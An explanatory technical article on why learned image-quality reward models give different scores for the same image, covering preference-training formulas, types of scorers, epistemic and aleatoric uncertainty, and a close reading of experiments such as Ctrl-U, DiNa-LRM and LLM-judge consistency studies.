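# Why learned image-quality scores vary for the same image

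## How a model learns to score images

A text-to-image generator can produce both good and bad pictures from the same written prompt. A reward model is a second network that helps to tell them apart. It takes a picture, usually together with its prompt, and computes a single numerical score, which should be higher for pictures that people like more. Researchers build reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. They can use the scores to rank generators, choose the best of fifty pictures, clean up a training set, or train a generator to make pictures that score higher.

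All of these uses treat the score as a measurement. Yet the same picture can get different scores if someone scores it twice, rewords the question or retrains the reward model. Part of this variation comes from random noise in the scoring, and part comes from uncertainty about what the right score is. Separating both from the real differences in quality between pictures that the score should measure requires knowing what the number means, which depends on how the model learned to produce it.

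### From choices to scores

Most reward models for images learn from comparisons. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which a user writes a prompt, sees two pictures and picks the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one and the user chooses again. Their training set held 583,747 judgments from 4,375 users. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators to rank four to nine pictures per prompt. These rankings also provide comparisons, with up to 36 in a ranking of nine pictures.

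Nobody in this process ever writes down a score. Training has to recover scores from the choices, most often with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two pictures for the same prompt, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half. For a margin of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The prediction rises to 88% for a margin of 2 and 95% for a margin of 3.

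For each training pair, the network scores both pictures, the formula turns the margin into a probability, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. With a margin of 1 in A's favor, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Each update nudges the preferred picture's score up and the other one down, and the nudge is larger when the person's choice had been given a lower probability. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target probability to one half for each picture.

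The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Because people compare only pictures made for the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. A score of 8.7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and two reward models need not share a zero or a range. *HPSv3*, by Ma, Wu and colleagues, reports average scores for popular generators from −0.24 to 10.55. On the scale of Xu and colleagues' model, the averages for another set of generators run from about −1.24 to 0.26.

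If one person has judged a pair once, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin grows. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the Bradley-Terry objective partly because the objective rewards ever larger margins even where both pictures deserve similar marks. The rest of the data limits the margin. Suppose people have judged a hundred similar pairs and chosen the same sort of picture 73 times. A network that gives all hundred pairs the same margin gets its lowest average loss at a margin of about 1. The 73% probability therefore describes a group of similar comparisons, and its accuracy depends on how well the network identifies which comparisons are similar. This matters because single judgments are common. In the training data of *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one annotator ranked each group of four pictures.

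A second formula goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, and it makes the noise in human judgment explicit. Suppose that a person looking at picture A perceives its quality as r_A plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A. The same goes for B, with its own σ_B, and the person picks whichever picture seems better at that moment. The difference between the two perceived qualities then follows a bell curve too, centred on the margin, with variance σ_A² + σ_B². The chance that it comes out above zero is

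P(A preferred) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, read σ as the ambiguity in human judgment. With a margin of 1 and both σ equal to 1, the formula predicts a 76% preference for A. Raise σ_B to 3, because B is the kind of picture that divides people, and the same margin predicts only 62%. Bradley-Terry has no such dial, since it assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison. Liu and colleagues use one σ for both pictures in a pair, while *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that predicts a separate variance for each picture.

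In Thurstone's formula, σ describes the variation in people's judgments, not in the network's own output. A network can compute exactly the same r_A every time and still attach a large σ_A to it.

Older image-quality models were trained to predict the average of several people's ratings of an image, rather than to learn from comparisons. The usual example is the LAION Aesthetics Predictor. According to *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), a survey, its second version adds five small layers to a frozen image encoder and trains them with ordinary regression losses, such as squared error. It scores the image without using the prompt. Unlike comparisons, ratings fix the zero and the unit of the scale, so a score of 7 means roughly what the raters meant by 7. But averaging hides disagreement, because an image that half the raters gave 4 and the other half gave 10 gets the same label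 as one that everybody gave 7. Ratings have recently returned in a more careful form. Jin and colleagues had annotators rate images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps against a detailed rubric, so that their model would learn which of two images is better and by how much.

### Four kinds of scorer

A picture gets the same score each time unless part of the calculation is random. Reward models fall into four groups that differ considerably in this respect.

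CLIP-based models came first and now serve mostly as baselines. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to place a picture and its caption close together as vectors. Kirstain and colleagues' PickScore fine-tunes CLIP on human choices. Its score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the picture's vector, times a learned constant. Wu and colleagues' HPSv2 fine-tunes CLIP in a similar way. Xu and colleagues' ImageReward is usually grouped with these models, but it uses a related network called BLIP, which mixes text and image features. A small output network then computes the score.

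None of the three involves a random step. The picture passes through the network once and the same weights multiply the same inputs, so by design the score is the same each time. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports its reward-model accuracies from a single pass over fixed inputs, on the grounds that there is no run-to-run variance to estimate. Its error analysis instead covers the quality of the best picture out of n, where the set of n pictures varies by chance.

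Vision-language models with a scoring output start from a much larger general model that can read images and text and normally replies in words. The builders attach an output that produces a number instead. Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 adds a small network to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. HPSv3 computes a score and a spread around that score, which its training loss uses to allow for inconsistent annotators. Both numbers come from a single pass without random sampling, so scoring the same image again gives the same pair.

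A vision-language judge is a general model that gives its scores as text. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash this way in *DiT-Reward*. They sent each picture with its prompt and asked for whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on prompt alignment, visual quality, realism and richness of detail, plus an overall score to one decimal place and a sentence of explanation. This type of model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next piece and, in ordinary use, picks one at random in proportion to them, so a picture that gets 7.4 on one run might get 7.8 on the next. An operator can often remove this randomness by making the model always pick the most probable piece. The wording of the scoring request is also part of the input, which isn't true of PickScore or HPSv3 in normal use.

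Jin and colleagues' Z-Reward shows that judges differ from scorers in having a random step. Their larger model, with 27 billion parameters, writes out some reasoning about the picture and then assigns a probability to each mark on the rating scale. The score is the average mark, weighted by those probabilities. Averaging avoids the randomness of sampling a single mark, but the model still samples the reasoning, and different reasoning can lead to different probabilities. Jin and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, to reproduce the probabilities without writing any reasoning. It is also a vision-language model and has the same task, but it has no random step.

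Latent reward models reuse an image generator's network. Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels, and they learn by removing noise from noisy latents. A latent reward model adds a score output to this network. The advantage is largely practical, since the model can score latents while the generator is training without first turning them into pixels. Yang and colleagues measured 54 milliseconds per picture for their latent model, against 89 for HPSv3.

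The catch is that the network has hardly ever seen a clean latent. So the builders add noise before scoring:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε

Here x_0 is the clean latent, ε is Gaussian noise and t sets the mixture. Each evaluation uses new noise, so the score is random by construction, as Liu and colleagues note. The amount of noise varies widely between models. Liu and colleagues use t = 0.4 by default, which gives a mixture of 60% image and 40% noise. Yang and colleagues use t = 0.005 because they reason that heavy noise would make the model score a damaged image instead of the original.

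Liu and colleagues also let Thurstone's σ grow with the noise. They set σ² to 0.01 + 2t², which is 0.01 for a clean picture and 0.33 at t = 0.4. A margin of 0.5 then predicts near-unanimous preference between clean pictures, but only a 73% preference at t = 0.4. At that point σ covers both the variation in people's judgments and the information that the added noise destroyed.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

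A scorer with no random step can still be badly wrong, and it will make the same error each time it scores the same image, so repeating the score won't reveal the error. The literature has two terms for this uncertainty about whether a score is right.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a reward model trained almost entirely on portraits and landscapes might be used to score a cutaway drawing of a steam engine. People might agree at once that the drawing is excellent, but the model was trained on few images like it, so a second copy retrained from a different random start could easily give it a very different score. Training on a few thousand labelled technical drawings would probably fix the problem.

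Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the judgments themselves. If half of all viewers love a portrait in glaring neon colours and the other half find it garish, a model could train on a million such portraits and still be unable to predict what the next viewer will think. Jin and colleagues expect such disagreement especially over aesthetics, realism and the finer points of whether a picture matches its prompt.

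A single pair of images can involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If ten people compare two pictures and seven choose A, the split between them is aleatoric, because people differ and asking more of them won't make them agree. But ten people is a small sample, and the standard error on that 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, so the true share could well be 60% or 80%. With a thousand people, the error falls to about 1.4 points. Uncertainty about the true share is epistemic because it shrinks with more data.

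The names for these kinds of uncertainty can be confusing. Some papers on image generation write "cognitive uncertainty" where others write "epistemic", which causes little trouble. "Statistical uncertainty" causes more, because its meaning varies between fields. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used introduction, gives "statistical" as another name for aleatoric. Physicists tend to use the same phrase for the error that comes from limited data, like the 14 points above. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes that error as epistemic and warns against equating "statistical" with "aleatoric". *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares usage in the two fields, finds the terms mixed up even within single references. When a paper reports the statistical uncertainty of a reward model, it is safest to check whether the quantity would shrink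 with more data.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, shows that the two preference formulas also assign aleatoric uncertainty differently. Bradley-Terry gives each picture one fixed reward and treats only the viewer's choice as random, so any uncertainty about the reward itself must be epistemic. If the reward instead has Gaussian noise of its own, as perceived quality does in Thurstone's account, part of the uncertainty about it is aleatoric. Two papers can report very different "reward uncertainty" for the same neon portrait because they started from different formulas, even though viewers disagree just as much in either case.

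The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also isn't fixed. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects several competing definitions. One defines epistemic uncertainty as how much the possible models disagree about an output, and another as what remains of the total uncertainty after subtracting an estimate of the aleatoric part. What counts as irreducible also depends on the model's inputs, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes about noise in general. If the network received each viewer's past choices, the split over the neon portrait might become quite predictable. Ordinary reward models receive only a picture and a prompt, so for them the split stays aleatoric.

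## What counts as the same input

When someone reports that the same image got different scores, the first question is what changed between scorings. Score variation is the difference among scores that a procedure has already produced. Uncertainty is how far those scores might be from the correct ones. Some kinds of variation are evidence of uncertainty, and others have little to do with it.

A score depends on four things:

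s = f(x, q, θ, ε)

Here x is the image file, and q is the accompanying text, which consists of the prompt and, for a vision-language judge, the scoring question. θ denotes the reward model's weights, and ε denotes any random numbers the scoring procedure draws. The simplest repetition is to run a deterministic model on the same file again. Other repetitions draw a new ε, make an edit to x or q that shouldn't matter, swap θ for a replica's weights, or replace x with another picture generated from the same prompt. All five can loosely be called "the same input", but the variance means something different in each.

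### A score that never changes

Deterministic models such as PickScore have no ε, so the accuracies in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* don't vary between runs. The best model in the comparison, HPSv3, agrees with human choices on only 66.8% of the pairs in ImageReward's test set, where guessing would give 50%, and it gets the same pairs wrong in every run.

Some of those misses may be on pairs that people disagree about. That is less likely in the study's spatial tests. In one of them, WhatsUp, the model gets a picture and two captions, only one of which places the objects correctly, and it should score that caption higher. HPSv2 does so 50.0% of the time and PickScore 50.6%. PickScore is perfectly repeatable, but its accuracy here is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The task is feasible, since the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches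 97.0%.

Zero repeat variance therefore means only that more passes are pointless, and the score can still be uncertain by any amount. A program that gave every picture a 7 would also have zero repeat variance.

### New random numbers

When a procedure has a random step, the experimenter has to make sure that nothing else changed. The repeat experiment in *PixelBench* (2026), a benchmark of pixel art made by language models, scored 144 artworks three times each, and the prompt text and image hashes matched the original run byte for byte. Without that check, the effect of an edited prompt on the scores could be mistaken for randomness.

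The average score over all the artworks was 74.3, 74.7 and 74.8 in the three passes. An average over 144 artworks can stay this steady even when individual scores move by several points. If each artwork's score moved independently with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average would move by only 4/√144, or a third of a point, which is roughly the variation across the three passes.

Variance over ε shows how far a single score may lie from the average that the same scorer would give over many runs. It is tempting to read more into it. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), a framework for comparing image generators, has its evaluator score each image four times for perceptual quality. From the mean μ and the variance v of the four scores, it computes

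P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B + 0.00001))

and declares a tie if the result lies between 0.42 and 0.58. The formula has the same shape as Thurstone's, but these variances come from the evaluator's random numbers and not from people's perceptions. Suppose the evaluator gives A 7.1 four times and B 7.0 four times. Both variances are zero, the denominator is about 0.003, and P is practically 1, even if viewers would split evenly between the two pictures. The rule does what it was built for, which is to stop a noisy evaluator from declaring winners on small differences. But it treats a consistent evaluator as a certain one.

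The same limit applies to latent reward models. Liu and colleagues drew new noise ten times for each pair, found only mild ambiguity about the winner, and called their model's scores reliable. Their test supports this in the sense that the model's preferences are largely consistent across noise draws.

### Edits that should not matter

Saving an image again in a slightly different format, trimming one row of pixels, or changing "rate this image" to "score this picture" does not change the correct score. If the model's score moves from 7.4 to 6.8 after such an edit, at least one of the two scores is wrong by 0.3 or more. Harmless edits can therefore prove that a model has made an error, even if the model is deterministic, as PickScore is.

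When a judge has a random step, part of the change in its score after an edit is due to chance. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies language models that score text responses, therefore defines one variance across exact repeats and another across versions of a response that keep its meaning but differ in wording, order or the placement of evidence. If the judge scores each version once, each score reflects both chance and the edit, so the two variances should be about equal when the edits have no effect. If, for example, the variance is 0.5 across versions and 0.2 across exact repeats, the edits account for the remaining 0.3. The calculation would work just as well for a judge of images.

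Low variance under edits is weaker evidence about a model's reliability than high variance, because the model might make the same mistake on every version. The edit also has to be harmless, and deciding whether it is takes judgment. Heavy JPEG compression, for example, leaves visible blocks, so a lower score afterwards is probably correct.

### Replicas

Retraining changes θ but not the file. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten text reward models, all fine-tuned from the same small language model on preference data, and uses the variance of their scores as the uncertainty. Different scores for the same file are evidence of epistemic uncertainty, because the training recipe didn't determine which score the file should get. Agreement is less informative because all ten models may share a mistake. An image can easily have zero variance when each replica scores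 it repeatedly, but a large variance across replicas.

The same paper also computes a variance without repeated scoring. It prompts a language model to score texts with an interval from a to b, meant to represent the variability in human scoring, and takes the variance of a uniform distribution over that interval, (b − a)²/12. An interval from 4 to 10, for example, gives a variance of 3. This variance is a guess about how much people differ, while the variance of the ten scores measures how much the replicas differ. The training method uses both as the uncertainty of a reward.

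### Different pictures from one prompt

An image generator run twice on the prompt "a dog in the snow" produces two different images, and a useful scorer should be able to give them different scores. The spread of scores across images from the same prompt therefore includes both real differences in quality and scoring errors.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) uses "reward variance" for the spread of scores across different pictures. It describes this variance as extremely small for CLIP and HPSv2.1 and treats that as a defect, because the scorers miss subtle differences between pictures. A small variance is desirable when the same file is scored repeatedly. Across different pictures, it may mean that the scorer misses real differences or that the pictures are about equally good, and the variance alone isn't enough to tell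 which.

The study of visual reasoning includes an experiment in which the variation comes entirely from the pictures. It generated fifty images per prompt with SD-Turbo, a fast generator, then drew 200 random subsets of each size and used a deterministic reward model to pick the best picture from each. With four pictures to choose from, the selected ones satisfied their prompts 55.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the draws because the available pictures differed. With fifty, the figure was 64.5% and the standard deviation was necessarily zero, since every draw contained the same fifty pictures.

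### How Ctrl-U measures uncertainty

*Ctrl-U* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a well-known method for training image generators, depends on the difference between scoring the same image again and scoring a new one. The paper reports that images generated under identical conditions often get quite different rewards, and attributes this to the "inherent cognitive uncertainty" of reward models, where "cognitive" means epistemic.

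*ControlNet++* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on ControlNet, an add-on that lets a user steer an image generator with a picture as well as a prompt. The user might supply a segmentation map, which marks every pixel of a bedroom as bed, wall, lamp and so on, and the generator should produce a bedroom with that layout. To make it follow such maps more closely, Li, Yang and colleagues ran an existing segmentation network on the generated picture, compared the resulting map with the supplied one, and trained the add-on to reduce the mismatch.

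Generating a full picture in fifty steps while storing what training needs would have taken about 340 GB of memory. Li and colleagues instead added some noise to a real training picture and had the generator remove it in one step. One-step removal works only when the noise is light, so they applied the reward only up to step 200 of about 1,000 on the noise scale.

Zhang and colleagues do this twice for each training picture, at two noise levels and with fresh noise. They get two reconstructions of the same bedroom and run the segmentation network on both. At each pixel the network gives a probability to every category, written ĉ₁ for one reconstruction and ĉ₂ for the other. The uncertainty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

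U₁ = Σ ĉ₁ log(ĉ₁ / ĉ₂)

U₂ swaps the two. For edges and depth, where the network outputs a value and not probabilities, U is the absolute difference between the two values. The training loss for each reconstruction is then

L / exp(U) + λU

where L is the original mismatch with the user's map. Suppose the network reads a pixel as 90% bed and 10% sofa in one reconstruction, and as 60% bed and 40% sofa in the other. U₁ is about 0.23, and the mismatch at that pixel counts at 80% of its normal weight. If the second reading is 10% bed and 90% sofa, U₁ rises to 1.76 and the weight drops to 17%. The term λU stops the generator from escaping the reward by making U large everywhere.

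### The results and the noise threshold

Zhang and colleagues report better control than ControlNet++ on all five of their benchmarks. Konovalova, Idrisov and colleagues (2025), in *Heeding the Inner Voice*, later retrained both methods under identical settings and got mixed results. For segmentation, mIoU measures the overlap between the user's map and the one extracted from the generated image, averaged over categories. SSIM measures the similarity of edge maps, and RMSE measures the typical error in depth.

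| Control | Zhang and colleagues: ControlNet++ | Zhang and colleagues: Ctrl-U | Konovalova and colleagues: ControlNet++ | Konovalova and colleagues: Ctrl-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU, higher is better) | 43.64 | 46.49 | 38.08 | 36.95 |
| Segmentation, COCO-Stuff (mIoU, higher is better) | 34.56 | 49.91 | – | – |
| Soft edges (SSIM, higher is better) | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.822 | 0.820 |
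| Line art (SSIM, higher is better) | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.810 |
| Depth (RMSE, lower is better) | 28.32 | 25.86 | 27.63 | 26.50 |

In tests by Konovalova and colleagues, Ctrl-U kept its advantage in control only for depth. On segmentation, it followed the map slightly less well, but its images were closer to real photographs as measured by FID, the statistical distance between generated and real images (35.00 against 39.04, where lower is better). However, Konovalova and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and they trained for fewer steps on segmentation than Zhang and colleagues did.

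The noise threshold may explain much of the original gain. Zhang and colleagues write that they used the same settings as ControlNet++, but their headline segmentation result comes from applying the reward up to step 400, and Li and colleagues stopped at 200 in all their experiments. Zhang and colleagues also tested other thresholds on ADE20K:

| Threshold | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
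| mIoU (higher is better) | 43.82 | 43.89 | 46.49 | 46.72 | 47.92 | 50.11 |
| FID (lower is better) | 29.70 | 30.34 | 28.61 | 31.04 | 32.98 | 34.21 |

At a threshold of 200, Ctrl-U beats ControlNet++ by 0.18 points of mIoU, but its FID is slightly worse than ControlNet++'s 29.49. Raising the threshold also helps without uncertainty weighting. When Konovalova and colleagues trained on depth maps with the plain reward, raising the threshold from 200 to 400 cut the error from 29.66 to 27.63 and left FID almost unchanged. That improvement of about 2.0 is nearly as large as Ctrl-U's original 2.5 advantage over ControlNet++ on depth.

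### What the two reconstructions can show

U is a poor measure of a reward model's uncertainty, though it may still be useful for training. The segmentation network is deterministic, so U comes entirely from differences between the two reconstructions. If they were identical, the network would extract the same map from both and U would be exactly zero, however unreliable that map was.

The depth version makes this easy to write down. Let d(x) be the depth that picture x really shows at some pixel, and e(x) the network's error there. The network outputs d(x) + e(x), so the gap between its two readings is

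[d(x₁) − d(x₂)] + [e(x₁) − e(x₂)]

The difference in d comes from the generator, which may have placed the lamp a little closer in one reconstruction. Only the difference in e comes from the reward model. The method can't separate the two, so it may discount a reward even when the model has read two different lamps accurately. It also misses any error that both readings share. If the network mistakes the same curtain for a wall in both reconstructions, U is zero and the wrong reward counts in full.

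Zhang and colleagues explain that they set a threshold because estimating uncertainty requires visually similar inputs, and heavy noise leads to more diverse reconstructions. This reasoning holds when two reconstructions show the same layout. The difference in d is then close to zero, so any disagreement must be an error in at least one reading, and the second reconstruction works like an edit that shouldn't matter. Zhang and colleagues also show examples in which the areas of high U overlap considerably with areas that the network labelled wrongly.

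But the threshold only makes similarity more likely. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how similar the pairs are, and a threshold of 400 is already doubtful. Konovalova and colleagues found that one-step reconstructions become increasingly blurry from around that point and the depth network's readings of them become unreliable. The results also don't fit the explanation closely. Control keeps improving up to a threshold of 700, where the reconstructions are least alike and U should measure uncertainty least well.

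Their test of the gap between the two noise levels points to the same difficulty. With no gap, mIoU is 45.33, which they attribute to the pictures being too similar for the disagreement to be informative. It peaks at 46.72 with a gap of three steps and falls to 44.88 with a gap of nine, where they consider the pictures too different. A measure of the reward model's ignorance shouldn't depend on the pictures differing by just the right amount. The mIoU scores are also close enough that retraining with another random seed might reorder them.

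The gains may also come from the term λU. Li and colleagues kept the reward network frozen, and Zhang and colleagues also use one off the shelf, so training can lower U only by changing the pictures. The term pushes the generator to make reconstructions for which the network gives similar outputs. When λ is 0.05 or 0.1, the method still discounts uncertain rewards but barely penalizes inconsistency, and mIoU is 43.06 or 43.47, slightly below ControlNet++. The gain appears when λ is 1. Ctrl-U may therefore work mainly by making the generator consistent, with little help from discounting uncertain rewards.

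A cleaner test would give the same reconstruction to several replicas of the segmentation network. Any disagreement would then have to come from the networks.

Even that test would concern a different kind of reward. Ctrl-U's reward models are a segmentation network, a depth network and two edge detectors, none trained on people's preferences between pictures. Li and colleagues chose such networks because image quality is subjective and control is a more objective goal. The defence that the two pictures look alike would also be weaker for a quality scorer, because two reconstructions can share every outline while one is slightly blurred. The blur should not change a segmentation network's output, but it should lower a quality score, so the resulting variance would correctly reflect that one picture is worse.

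## Why one fixed model can score the same image differently

A reward model with fixed weights can give the same image two different scores. This happens either because the scoring procedure draws random numbers or because the input has changed in a way that shouldn't affect the score, such as a typo in the scoring question.

### Noise added before scoring

Latent reward models are the simplest case to study because their builders add randomness deliberately. Liu and colleagues measured its effect on their model, DiNa-LRM. They took 1,000 random image pairs from the test set of HPDv3, the dataset of human comparisons also used to train HPSv3. At each of five noise levels, they scored both images in every pair ten times, adding fresh noise to the pair each time.

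The repeat variance is the variance of each picture's ten scores, averaged over all the pictures. The margin is the score of the picture that people preferred minus the score of the other one. A pair's flip rate is the smaller of the two pictures' shares of wins across the ten comparisons. A pair that splits nine to one has a flip rate of 0.1, and a pair that splits evenly has the maximum of 0.5.

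In the table below, the standard deviation is the square root of the repeat variance, and the ratio is the mean margin divided by that standard deviation.

| Noise level t | Repeat variance | Standard deviation | Mean margin | Ratio | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000657 | 0.026 | 0.267 | 10.4 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.00453 | 0.067 | 0.564 | 8.4 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.0239 | 0.155 | 0.929 | 6.0 | 0.023 |
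| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.344 | 1.252 | 3.6 | 0.029 |
| 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.474 | 1.405 | 3.0 | 0.063 |

The repeat variance is about 340 times as large at the heaviest noise as at the lightest. Yet even at t = 0.8, about 94% of comparisons agree with the majority result for their pair.

Variance exaggerates the change because it squares deviations from the mean. The standard deviation grows about 18 times and the mean margin about 5 times, so the ratio of margin to standard deviation falls from 10 to 3. At a ratio of 3, a typical pair is still fairly unlikely to reverse. If the two scores in a pair vary independently, the standard deviation of their margin is √2 times that of a single score, or 0.67 at t = 0.8. The mean margin is 2.1 of these standard deviations above zero, so a pair with that margin would reverse about 2% of the time.

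The same calculation at t = 0.4 predicts a reversal about once in 100,000 comparisons, but the measured flip rate is 2.3%. The difference comes from close pairs, whose margins are well below the mean. A pair with a margin of only 0.1 would reverse about a third of the time at that noise level. The measured rate corresponds to about 230 minority results among 10,000 comparisons. These would come from 46 pairs if every unstable pair split evenly, or from 230 pairs if each produced a single minority result. The winner therefore changed at least once for between about 5% and 23% of the pairs.

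### Why the margins grow with the noise

The margin probably grows as noise destroys more of the picture because Liu and colleagues made σ² grow with the noise in the training formula. The formula divides the margin by √(2σ²), which is 0.14 at t = 0.01 and 1.61 at t = 0.8, so the same confidence requires a much larger gap between two scores at the higher noise level. After this division, the mean margin falls from 1.9 to 0.9, as expected when the picture is harder to see.

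Most of the growth in repeat variance also comes from a change of scale. Relative to 2σ², it grows by a factor of only 2.7. A repeat variance of 0.02 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The flip rate has no units, so it is easier to compare between models.

The measured flip rates may be somewhat low. During training, both pictures in a pair receive the same noise. This probably pushes both scores in a similar direction, so part of the noise's effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether their repeat test also shared the noise. If it did, scoring each picture separately would produce more reversals. Ten draws also understate the flip rate of very close pairs. If a pair's order were random, ten draws would rarely split exactly five to five, so the measured flip rate would average about 0.38 instead of 0.5.

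Even so, noise can explain only a small part of DiNa-LRM's errors. At t = 0.4, the model's choice differs from the human choice on 25% of HPDv3 pairs. A single comparison differs from the model's majority choice over repeated comparisons 2.3% of the time. If removing the noise corrected an error in every one of those cases, the model would still be wrong on more than 22% of pairs.

Removing the noise would lower accuracy, which is best when t is between about 0.3 and 0.7 and drops both for clean latents and at t = 0.8. The lightest noise gives the most repeatable rankings, but not the most accurate ones. Noise also helps in training: the model averaged 64.9% over four test sets when trained only on clean latents and 70.7% when trained across all noise levels.

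### Combining several noise levels

Scoring an image several times with new noise and averaging the results reduces repeat variance. Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n, so three draws at t = 0.4 would cut the standard deviation from 0.155 to about 0.09.

DiNa-LRM has an option that Liu and colleagues call noise ensembling, although it involves only one model. It adds noise to the picture at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and passes all three versions through the generator's network. It then joins the three sets of features into one longer input for the scoring head, which computes a single score, so there is no averaging of scores.

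This raised mean accuracy from 71.49% to 72.48%. More than half of the gain came from one of the four test sets, HPDv2, where accuracy rose from 82.13% to 84.31%. Accuracy on HPDv3 fell from 75.04% to 74.86%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to different noise levels bringing out different features of a picture, and say that letting σ grow with the noise encourages the model to learn features that complement each other. This fits the results better than the cancelling of random noise, which probably isn't the cause because it should also have helped a version of the model trained with a constant σ. The option lowered that version's mean accuracy from 70.68% to 70.41%. They also expect the combined score to be more stable, but their repeat test covers only single noise levels, so the accuracy figures are the only evidence for the option.

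### Sampled text in vision-language judges

A vision-language judge has its random step at the end of the calculation. For every possible next piece of text i, the network computes a number z_i, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Suppose that at T = 1 the judge assigns a 60% probability to a mark of 7 and 40% to a mark of 8. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these probabilities to 69% and 31%. As T approaches zero, the probability of a 7 approaches 100%.

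If the judge writes nothing before the mark, the probabilities it assigns to the possible marks determine how much its score varies between runs. For example, if it assigns 20% to 6, 41% to 7 and 39% to 8 for a picture, the average mark is 7.19 and the standard deviation of a single run is 0.74, so two runs will often differ by a full point. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.24. If the judge writes some reasoning first, that reasoning may differ between runs and change the probabilities, which can add to the variance.

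Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how much this matters for models that judge text. They ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, which used the SummaC benchmark, the models judged whether a summary agreed with the facts in an article. In another, which used MT-Bench, they chose which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better or declared a tie.

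They measure agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. Plain percentages can mislead because if a judge gives the same label 95% of the time, two unrelated runs would already agree on about 90% of cases.

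| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

None of the three reaches 0.8 on either task. If the two SummaC labels were equally common, an alpha of 0.326 would mean that two runs of Llama disagree on about a third of the summaries, compared with half under random guessing. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in agreement.

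Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of conversations. At least one run differed in the other 38.7%, so at least 13% of all its verdicts went against the most common one. DiNa-LRM's flip rate at its default noise level is 2.3%. The comparison is rough because MT-Bench tests text and allows ties, but it shows that a random step at the end of a calculation can change rankings much more than one at the beginning.

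The results for text don't apply directly to pictures, and the steady averages in PixelBench don't show how much individual scores moved. *MultiBanana* (Oshima, Miyake and colleagues, 2025) provides an indirect limit on the noise. It tests generators that combine several reference pictures into a new one, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. On 32 samples that three people also rated, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.69 and Gemini's at 0.57.

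Random noise in a judge's scores can't correlate with anything, so the square of the scores' correlation with another measure can't exceed the share of their variance that isn't noise. The squared correlation is 0.48 for GPT-5 and 0.33 for Gemini, so repeat noise makes up at most about half of the variance in GPT-5's scores and two thirds in Gemini's. These limits are loose, and they are also uncertain because they come from 32 samples. The 95% interval for GPT-5's correlation runs from about 0.45 to 0.84, and at the lower end, noise could make up as much as 80% of the variance.

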